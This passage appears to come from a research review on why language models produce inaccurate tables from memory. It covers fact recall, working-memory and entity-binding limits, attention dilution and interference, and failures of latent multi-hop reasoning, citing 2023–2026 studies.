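Tests of single facts support the view that popularity matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. One of the hardest types asks for a little-cited computer scientist's field and one real piece of that person's work, such as a paper. Among 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. Newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size.

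According to Li, an arbitrary fact takes up space in a model that clever training cannot reduce. A model can guess that a university was founded some time in the last 500 years, but picking out the right year still takes about 9 bits of information (2⁹ is 512). Models can store an estimated two to four bits per parameter. A small model asked for a table of obscure universities and their founding years will therefore get most of the years wrong, however the request is split up. That would help to explain why larger models generally did better on RelationalFactQA. Calderon and colleagues found that the limit for the leading models may be recall instead of storage.

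Models can also get a table's contents wrong when they don't have to produce the table. *TeleTables* (2026) tested open-weight models with multiple-choice questions about tables in the technical standards for mobile networks. The prompt named the table and the document but did not include them. The models averaged about 35% correct, even with each model's most common answer out of 16 attempts taken as its final answer. This knowledge is very specialized, and a model could hardly have it unless the document was in its training text.

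The effect of table size is harder to explain by recall. In WikiTabGen, scores for both keys and other cells fell as tables got bigger. Larger tables may well include more obscure entities, which would lower scores under any prompting method. But Berkovitch and colleagues report a smaller decline with row-by-row and cell-by-cell prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the full-table prompt did better on tables of 101 to 250 cells, and the row-by-row method did better on larger ones. Both methods require the same facts, so output length must have some effect of its own.

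### Encyclopedia articles from memory

Scores on point-wise tests may also overestimate p, because people choose the questions. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to avoid this by letting models choose the subjects. They asked a model to write an encyclopedia article from memory about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles about the subjects linked from that one, and so on. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B wrote about 120,000 each.

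Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample, compared each claim with the Wikipedia page on the article's subject, and labeled it supported, refuted or unverifiable from the evidence. In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, 567 had subjects with a Wikipedia page. In those, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. The share supported is more than 21 percentage points below GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%.

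The share of supported claims was 94.0% for subjects one link away from Bush and 56.0% for those six links away. Nearly all of the drop came from a rise in unverifiable claims, from 4% to 43%, while refuted claims stayed at 2% or less. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model still contains knowledge about these subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a follow-up, leaves open whether the unverifiable claims are rare knowledge or plausible inventions.

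For tables, it matters a lot how unverifiable claims are counted. If they are all counted as wrong, 68.4% of claims are correct and 15% of five-column rows would be complete. If they are left out, 97.1% of the remaining claims are correct and 86% of the rows would be complete.

An article is also easier than a table in that its writer can leave out a birth year it is unsure of and mention something else, while a table with a birth-year column needs one for every person. Accuracy should therefore be higher on claims the model chooses itself than on the cells of a requested table. The comparison with MMLU is also loose, since a multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among the options. Saeed and Razniewski themselves point out that writing a long article mixes recall with composition. Their result shows that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to what a model produces at length, but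 it does not show whether the model would have got the same claims right as separate questions.

### What unreliable recall leaves unexplained

If errors are independent, as the p^k calculation assumes, a wider table should have fewer complete rows, but each column should stay just as accurate. The chance of getting a surname right wouldn't depend on how many other cells are in the row. Yet GPT-4.1 lost surnames from Italy's football squad as the table got wider. Independent errors cannot explain this, and neither can ignorance of the surnames, since the model listed all of them when asked for nothing else.

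A defender of the recall explanation could drop the assumption that errors are independent. Perhaps a model leaves out a player when it cannot recall that player's statistics, so adding columns leads to missing rows. That would also fit the table of US counties, which shrank to 51 rows when the request included areas. It would be easy to test this by adding dozens of columns whose values the model certainly knows and checking whether the surnames still disappear. Satriani and colleagues added mostly season-by-season statistics, such as yellow cards, which a model may well not know, so their experiment cannot show whether failed recall caused the omissions.

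The experiment that moved only the surname column is harder to reconcile with this idea. The model's knowledge of each player was the same in every version, but it recovered fewer surnames when that column was near the middle, so the order in which it had to write the facts affected its recall.

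## Working-memory limits and attention dilution

The football experiment suggests that the way a model writes a table affects what it recalls. Papers often conflate two possible explanations. A working-memory limit is a cap on how many things a model can handle at once, such as columns, conditions, and pairs of entity and value. Attention dilution is a loss of focus in longer text, because the model divides a fixed amount of attention among more words. A wide table could run into either problem. Requesting fewer columns should help with a working-memory limit, while splitting a long table into short ones should reduce dilution.

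### Working memory when all the text stays visible

In people, working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can look back at the request and every row it has already written each time it writes a token, so it does not have to hold that text in mind. But its internal state has a fixed size. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (the residual stream) that every layer reads and adds to. When the model is about to write a cell, this list must somehow reflect which entity the row describes, which column comes next, what the filter requires and which entities the table already contains. A working-memory limit in a transformer is therefore a limit on how many such items the internal state can handle in one step.

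Models do show something like this limit on the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The model sees a series of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 24-letter series to 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. All of them did worse as N rose, even though the whole series stayed in the prompt. Gong used d′, a measure of how well the models told matches from non-matches, which is 0 at chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. Most of the errors came from lures, letters that had appeared in a nearby but wrong position. At N = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

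Gong tested two possible causes. The model's attention may be too spread out to pick the right letter from its neighbors. Or attention may pick the right letter, but traces of other letters may mix into the model's internal state and spoil the decision, which researchers call interference. Sharpening the attention of the most important parts of the network raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the trace of every letter except the right one raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. The largest model's score at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its normal score at N = 2. When the models missed a true match, their attention was usually in the right place. At N = 2, it was elsewhere in only 16% of the misses.

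Performance improved when Gong changed the internal state, which is good evidence that interference limits models of this size on this task. But a series of 24 letters is far too short to show how attention dilution affects long tables, which can have thousands of tokens.

### How models attach values to entities

Row alignment depends on entity binding, the way a model tracks which value belongs to which entity. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model must link the colors to the shapes, as well as record them, to say which shape is green.

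Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds matching markers, which they call binding ID vectors, to its internal representations of "Alice" and "France", and a different pair to those of "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches Bob's.

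Feng and Steinhardt tested this by editing the internal state of LLaMA-30B. When they swapped the markers on the two countries, the model behaved as if Alice lived in Bangkok, and its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the markers on the two names, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

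Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model has trouble telling similar markers apart. With two people in the prompt, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when their markers were nearly the same. A list of 200 counties would need many more markers, and if these have to share a limited space, some could end up close together. The two researchers did not test lists that long.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went up to 20 pairs. Their prompts contained statements such as "Ann loves ale" and "Tim loves tea", and the model then had to say what Tim loves. They found that models combine three ways of locating the answer:

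- The model can remember that Tim came fourth and take the drink from the fourth statement.
- It can look for the statement that contains Tim's name.
- It can follow a direct pointer to the word "tea".

To tell the three methods apart, researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another, so that each method would lead to a different answer. Position alone determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior, and many of the other answers came from nearby statements. The other two methods were more precise and made up for much of position's weakness there. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

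For tables, this suggests that models should misplace values most often in the middle of a long list, and that a misplaced value should usually come from a nearby row. Satriani and colleagues did not count misplaced values, so their data cannot confirm this. But *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) later tested lists of pairs and found that a wrong value was no more likely than chance to come from a neighboring pair. Its prompts had 256 tokens of other text between the list and the question, which may have changed how the models searched.

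A model can also hold the information it needs without using it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters and examined its internal state. While the model was reading about one character, its state also contained the previous character's traits, stored in a separate form. The model used this second record to work out who came after whom, but not to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall, even though a simple classifier could read the answer from it.

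They then wrote sentences that seem to require a model to attach two pairings to the same word, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 all struggled with questions like "What does Bob prepare?" Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, could answer them. Limits measured in older or smaller models may therefore be much looser in the models of late 2026.

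### How many pairs a model can handle

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the limit in 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of entities, each paired with a task, then asked for one entity's task. They recorded the shortest list at which the model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with a single pair. Among the 29 models that could handle at least one pair, that length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list tested. The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for those trained with newer methods. In a separate, finer measurement of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling the number of parameters raised capacity by about 77%.

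Tables in RelationalFactQA have 27 rows on average, which would exceed the capacity of most of these models if they had to keep all the rows distinct at once. But the capacity test requires a harder search than writing a row does. A model filling in the area of Maricopa County has just written "Maricopa", so it doesn't have to pick that name out of a list.

These results also do not show why the models fail. Suppose a model keeps a pair with probability s and finds a kept pair with probability a. Apart from lucky guesses, its accuracy is s × a, so a model that keeps half the pairs and always finds them would score the same as one that keeps every pair but finds only half. Ravulapalli and Chadha make this point and add that longer lists also contain more tokens. Without a comparison at equal token length, a drop in accuracy could come from the number of pairs or from the extra text.

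Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of entries in up to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". Each category's value was updated many times, and the model had to report the latest one. The most relevant experiment varied only the number of categories the model had to report, while the stream always contained 46 categories with either 125 or 350 values each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost 100% accurate when it had to report two categories and less than 5% accurate when it had to report all 46. Accuracy also fell for other models, though more slowly for larger ones.

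This closely resembles the composition gap, but with facts from the prompt instead of the weights. Given the same amount of text, the model could report the latest values of a few categories but not of all of them at once. The answer for 46 categories was also longer, so the experiment controls for input length but not output length. The instructions named the categories before the stream began, so a model tracking only two may mark the relevant entries as it reads, which is less useful when every entry is relevant. That would be a form of working-memory limit, but Wang and Sun did not test this explanation.

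Wang and Sun's other results point to interference as the main difficulty. Wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category, and with very many updates the models began to give values that had never appeared. Telling a model to forget the old values helped little. Among the open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while maximum context length made no significant difference. When Wang and Sun lengthened each value from one word to ten, accuracy fell below 40% for every model they tested.

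Models also follow instructions less reliably when given many at once. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews a 2025 test of 20 models in which the best followed only 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions. In another test it reviews, models had to write a text that included between 3 and 20 given words. They did much worse as the number of words grew, and whether a model used a word depended on its place in the list. A request for 20 columns is also a list of instructions, so a model might drop some columns for the same reason.

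Ravulapalli and Chadha also bound the chance of getting several values right at once, whether or not the errors cluster. It is at most the chance of getting the hardest value right, and at least 1 minus the sum of the individual error rates. For a row of five cells, each correct 90% of the time, the chance that the whole row is correct is between 50% and 90%. Tests that ask for one pair at a time cannot show where in this range a model falls.

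### How attention spreads over more text

A transformer looks back at earlier text through attention. A typical model has many attention heads, which are small units that each search the earlier text for something different. A head gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is to the token the model is working on. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

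weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … )

where sᵢ is the score of token i, e is about 2.718, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can see. The head's output is an average of the information at all these tokens, weighted accordingly.

Because the weights must add up to 1, extra tokens take weight away from the relevant one. Suppose that one relevant token has score s and n others all have score 0. Since e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight is

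e^s / (e^s + n)

The table below shows how quickly this falls when s is 5, and how high the score would have to be to keep the weight at 0.60:

| Other tokens (n) | Weight when s = 5 | Score needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

With 10,000 other tokens in the context, 98.5% of the attention head's output comes from tokens that don't matter. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as a fixed budget shared by more and more positions, and distinguishes it from the growing amount of computation that attention requires over long texts.

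The last column shows why models can overcome dilution. To keep the same attention weight in a text a hundred times as long, a relevant token needs a score only 4.6 points higher, because weight grows exponentially with the score. A model trained on long texts can learn to give relevant tokens higher scores. It can also learn to give irrelevant tokens scores far below 0, so that they take up almost no weight even when there are many of them.

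Having many heads also helps. Each head has its own scores and weights, so one can attend to the entity in the current row while another attends to the next column name, without the two targets competing for weight. Later layers can then use what the heads retrieve. Gong proved that in a small transformer with a single attention layer, competition among earlier letters limits performance on the N-back task, and that a second layer removes the limit. The first layer copies the letter from N places back, and the second compares it with the current one.

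Engineers can also change the formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, a 2026 paper, attributes failures in searching document collections of about a million tokens to the spread of attention. It tests multiplying all the scores by a number proportional to log n. If the multiplier is c × log n, the relevant token's weight becomes n^(cs) / (n^(cs) + n), which does not shrink as n grows as long as c × s is at least 1. The paper also tests letting the model attend only to a shortlist of documents.

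Two attention patterns that models learn in training make dilution worse. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models give more attention to the beginning and end of a text than to the middle, regardless of where the important material is. They also give a large share to the first few tokens, called attention sinks, which leaves less for everything else. Attention weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, and the first tokens are a convenient place to put the excess because every later token can attend to them.

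### Similar text does more damage than long text

The calculation above assumes that the other tokens are all equally irrelevant. Text that resembles the target gets higher scores and takes far more weight. With s = 5, a second token that also scores 5 takes as much weight as about 148 tokens that score 0. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) proves more generally that severe dilution is unavoidable when many distractors have scores close to those of the useful tokens.

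*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared how neutral text and similar statements affect a model's recall of a single fact. Each prompt included a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words, or consisted of more statements of the same form about other nouns and sometimes about the river itself. The total length was the same in both cases. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

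Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of it, and three other models did about as well up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was the exception, with 91% at 2,048 tokens. When competing statements replaced the neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, models were 97% to 100% accurate when there was no such conflict and 25% to 52% accurate when there was at least one. Statements about other nouns made very little difference. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so Liu could not tell whether statements about other nouns would reduce accuracy at those lengths.

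Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement received. Over more than 126,000 trials, this attention accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B did well until the correct statement's share of attention fell to about 35%, then quickly got worse. These results support the idea that losing attention to the relevant text causes errors, and suggest that length alone is a poor guide to when this will happen. The evidence is correlational because Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether accuracy changed.

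Earlier evidence that length alone lowers accuracy came from an experiment by other researchers that hid the extra text from the model's attention but kept the position numbers as if it were there. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens. Dilution cannot explain this loss, since hidden tokens take no attention weight. Liu found that hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. The drop probably occurs because hiding text leaves large gaps in the position numbers that the model never saw in training.

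However, extra text can sometimes reduce accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that unrelated text can greatly reduce accuracy when a model must track several pairs. With one pair, 256 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by less than two percentage points, in line with Liu's results. With eight pairs, the median accuracy of eight models fell from 54% to 20%. Filler's effect may therefore depend on how many pairs the model is handling, which neither explanation predicts by itself.

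### Missed links in long reports

In *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?*, Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied what they call memory drift by asking models to list the pairs of connected people in a long text. They used two fictional collections of intelligence reports written to train analysts. Each prompt contained short descriptions of many people. Some were connected, for example by a shared activity or organization, and the rest were distractors. The researchers varied the number of connections and how far apart the connected people appeared in the prompt. They tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

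Their measure of memory drift runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). It rewards correct connections and penalizes missed ones twice as heavily as invented ones:

memory drift = 1 − max(0, (2 × correct − 0.5 × invented − missed) / (2 × total))

where "total" is the number of true connections. If a model finds two of three connections and invents none, its drift is 1 − (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. For a model that invents nothing, the formula works out as 1.5 times the share of connections it missed, up to a maximum of 1. A model that finds a third of the connections therefore gets the same score as a model that finds none, and the measure makes moderate losses look severe.

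For GPT-4o, drift rose sharply after about 2,000 tokens, a small fraction of the text it can accept. The rise came after about 2,500 tokens for Gemini 2, about 1,800 for Llama 3 and under 1,000 for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o rarely invented connections, even in long prompts, but it missed more of the real ones as prompts grew. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. o1, a model trained to reason before answering, did no better than GPT-4o, and did somewhat worse beyond 2,000 tokens.

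The pattern resembles the missing rows in closed-book tables, but the study cannot separate dilution from a working-memory limit. Longer prompts contained more people, and the distractors were the same kind of description as the targets, so the model had more descriptions to compare as well as more text to search. The number of connections also mattered at every length. Even short prompts had higher drift when they contained more connections, which suggests a limit on relationships as well as on text. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have different thresholds, since Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences.

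### Losing sight of the request

As a model writes a closed-book table, the request at the beginning makes up a smaller and smaller share of the text. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, studies this situation. If every token had the same average attention score, the request's share of attention would equal its share of the text. A 50-token request would get 10% of the attention once the model had written 450 tokens, and about 3% at the end of a 1,500-token table, the average length in the test by Berkovitch and colleagues. Real scores are not equal, but the attention measured in the paper fell along a similar curve.

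If attention dilution affects tables, a model should follow the request less closely as the table gets longer. It might include counties that do not meet the filter, or change how it rounds numbers. It would probably not lose track of the columns, because each finished row shows what the next one should look like. Satriani and colleagues counted errors by type, so their counts do not show whether errors became more common further down the table.

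### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions when one thing changes and the rest stays the same:

| Change | If working memory is the limit | If attention dilution is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More facts requested from the same text | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| More irrelevant text, same number of facts | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| More rows, same columns | Little change, unless the model must compare rows | Later rows get worse |

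Most of the evidence fits a working-memory limit better than attention dilution. Wang and Sun kept the input the same and found that accuracy collapsed as they requested more values, while Liu added up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text and found almost no loss. The effect of text that resembles the answer is harder to classify, because such text draws attention away from the right place, as dilution does, but also causes interference inside the model, which Gong treats as a limit on working memory. Gong and Liu seem to disagree about which matters. Gong's models usually attended to the right letter when they missed a match, while Liu's made more errors when they attended less to the right statement. Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Liu's competing statements contained the noun in the question, and when Gong's models mistook a lure for a match, they too had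 usually attended to a neighboring letter instead of the target.

Neither attention dilution nor a working-memory limit explains why the county table stopped after 51 rows once the request included areas. Dilution should affect long outputs most, and this one was short. A working-memory limit is not a much better explanation, since one more column adds little to what the model must handle in each row. The football squad table, with more than 50 columns, is a more likely example of such a limit, though its output also grew longer.

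The results from Berkovitch and colleagues' split prompts limit how many errors either effect can explain. Asking for a single cell should remove nearly all the pressure on working memory and attention, yet GPT-4o filled in cells no more accurately this way, so most of its cell errors probably had some other cause. With row-by-row prompts, performance declined less as tables got bigger. Attention dilution would produce this pattern, but these prompts also give early mistakes fewer chances to affect later cells.

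### From facts in the prompt to facts in the weights

Almost all of these experiments put the answer somewhere in the prompt, but a model filling in a closed-book table has to recall it. The area of Maricopa County, for example, is not in the prompt, so competing text cannot draw attention away from it. Feng and Steinhardt similarly distinguish pairings from the prompt, which models keep in their temporary internal state, from facts learned in training, which they recall from their weights. A model that cannot track 20 pairs in a prompt may still have no trouble recalling the areas of 20 counties one after another.

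Dilution and interference could affect everything else the model has to look up as it writes, because all of it is in the text. The model must find the request, including the filter and column names, and identify the entity in the current row. It must also check the earlier rows to avoid repeating one and to work out where it is in the list.

The entity is probably the safest of these, because its name is only a few tokens back and usually comes first in the row. The other rows contain similar names and values for different entities, but in Liu's tests such statements did little harm in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the average table in the test by Berkovitch and colleagues is shorter than that. Problems are more likely with near-duplicates, such as the many Washington Counties, because a model that looks back for "Washington" will find several rows with different values. They are also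 more likely when the key comes late in the row, as in some versions of the football table.

A model has to use many earlier entries at once to avoid listing a county twice or to count the finished rows, much as models did in the tests by Wang and Sun. Difficulty doing this may contribute to repeated, missing or miscounted rows, but it does not explain why a model would write the wrong area for a county it has just named.

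The results may apply more directly to models that think before they answer. Such a model can write out the values it recalls and then copy them into the table, which requires finding the right value for each row among many similar numbers in its draft. It might recall every area correctly and still put some in the wrong rows. If it also corrected itself while thinking, the draft would contain two values for the same county, the kind of conflict that did the most damage in Liu's experiment. Researchers could check for these errors by comparing the values in a model's draft with those in its final table.

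## Missing mechanisms for combining stored facts

Satriani and colleagues wrote that models lack the mechanisms to compose facts into tables, but did not describe what such a mechanism would do. Researchers who study much shorter questions are more specific. They think training gives a transformer a huge number of separate facts but no general way to use one fact to find another, or to compare two. The model can then combine facts mainly in ways that its training text included.

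Most of the evidence comes from two-hop questions, which require using one fact to look up another. "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" depends on two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon, called the bridge entity, links the two facts but isn't named in the question. Testers usually make the model answer immediately, because a model that first wrote "John Lennon" would then need to recall only one more fact. The model must therefore identify Lennon and look up his spouse entirely inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning.

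### The compositionality gap

In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model answers two simpler questions correctly but gets the two-hop question that combines them wrong. This differs from the composition gap. A two-hop question has one short answer, which the model must work out from facts it has not written down. Every cell in a table of counties and areas could be a point-wise question, so the model has nothing to work out. A model could chain facts badly and still write a good table of counties, or chain them well and write a bad one.

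*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports results for three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They recalled nearly every fact in a set of 20 chains but correctly answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 questions that required combining those facts. A typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate answer and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

Tests can overstate the gap between recalling facts and combining them, because a model can answer a question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked for each fact in several wordings and kept a combined question only if the model was right every time. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases that an ordinary check would have kept and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, but most of the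 failures remained.

Tests can overestimate how well a model chains facts if it can guess the answers. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may say "United States" because her name and that country often appear together in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together.

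### Two lookups in one pass

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order. LLaMA 2 13B (2023) has 40 layers, so if it identifies Lennon at layer 20, it has only layers 21 to 40 in which to find his spouse. If it can retrieve that fact only in earlier layers, the lookup fails.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these steps in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, they dropped the "Imagine" question if the model said "Yoko Ono" when asked only for "the spouse of Imagine". To read the internal state at a given layer, they copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. If the description named Lennon, they concluded that the state represented him.

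When LLaMA 2 13B answered a question correctly, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8, at the word "Imagine" or its equivalent, and the final answer became readable around layer 17, at the last word of the question. Information about the bridge passed from the first of these words to the second mostly in the middle layers.

Biran and colleagues then examined questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in these cases than in the successful ones, by an average of 0.2 to 3 layers. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so a late bridge can't explain every failure.

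The most direct test in "Hopping Too Late", which studied questions that require two lookups in sequence, was back-patching. This means taking the internal state from a later layer, putting it into an earlier layer and letting the model continue, so that it can use the layers in between a second time. Depending on the model and the word patched, this corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers. A correction counted if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has hundreds of pairs, so luck may account for some of them. The paper does not offer back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Still, the results suggest that many failures occurred because of where in the network the second lookup happened.

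More recently, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reported that in a substantial share of questions put to Llama 3, the final answer became readable before the bridge entity did, and that this happened more often as chains got longer. The model would not show this pattern if it always finished one lookup before starting the next. Biran and colleagues had already expected that other routes to the answer exist. The account of early and late layers therefore explains some failures well but does not fully describe how models answer such questions.

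### Why the later layers may not know the fact

To see why the second lookup fails, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts about made-up entities. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions.

The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from the group it had seen in combinations, whether or not the first fact did. When the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

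Zhang and colleagues traced this to differences in what the layers do. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to look anything up. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity was ready only at layer 5, and the remaining layers had to perform a lookup that they had learned for some facts but not for others. When the researchers gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four and ran the stack as a loop, the model could use those weights for both lookups, and it generalized to all the kinds of question it had failed on.

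Larger experiments with invented facts show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people from a population of 100,000, but failed questions about the same people that combined two facts, such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" They failed even when they correctly named the friend and gave the friend's birthday in separate answers.

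In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two fictional facts, but they could sometimes combine a fictional fact with a real one learned in their original training. Real facts may be easier to combine because they appear in many contexts and combinations during that training. Users mostly ask for tables of real facts, so experiments with invented people probably exaggerate how badly a model will combine facts about countries or Nobel laureates.

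### Comparing facts and searching backwards

Table requests often require operations other than chaining, such as filtering and sorting, in which the model must check or compare values. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, call such uses of stored facts knowledge manipulation. They trained models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about up to half of those people, and tested the models on the other half. They gave each major an arbitrary "luckiness" score so that they could test rankings no model had seen before.

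The models could recall birth dates and majors almost perfectly, but often couldn't use them without first writing them down. These are the results for a small GPT-2-style model after training on questions about 50,000 people:

| Question | Chance | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
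| Is this person's major luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model learned to answer the question about even months, but it needed tens of thousands of examples to sort twelve months into two groups. With 10,000 examples, it was right only 75.9% of the time. Practice in writing the facts first did little to improve its accuracy when it had to answer immediately.

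A language model trained on biographies that began with a person's name could give the person's birth date when given the name. But when researchers gave it a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer and asked only for the person's first name, accuracy was close to zero. More data and larger models did not help. The model succeeded only if the training text had put some of the details before the name. Another team found the same effect at about the same time and called it the reversal curse, meaning that a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

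Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8% of the time. It could work out the previous Bible verse, though, by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the text, because numbers appear on both sides of each verse. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models cannot serve as databases.

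These GPT-4 results date from 2023, with a few examples rechecked in May 2024, and are now out of date. The underlying problem may persist, since Calderon and colleagues still asked about each fact in both directions in their 2026 test. For well-known facts, ordinary text often supplies both directions. Many web pages list people by year of birth, for example, so a model trained on them doesn't have to reverse the fact.

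### What newer models can do without writing

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on chains of real facts that are unlikely to appear together, and required them to answer immediately. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age when he died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
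|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more tokens to process before they answered. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a just under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated its score. Even so, the increase since GPT-4 is large.

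*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test on three open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning turned off. The questions chained facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The test included a chain only if the model could answer each question in it separately. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, they answered 100% of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of those with three hops.

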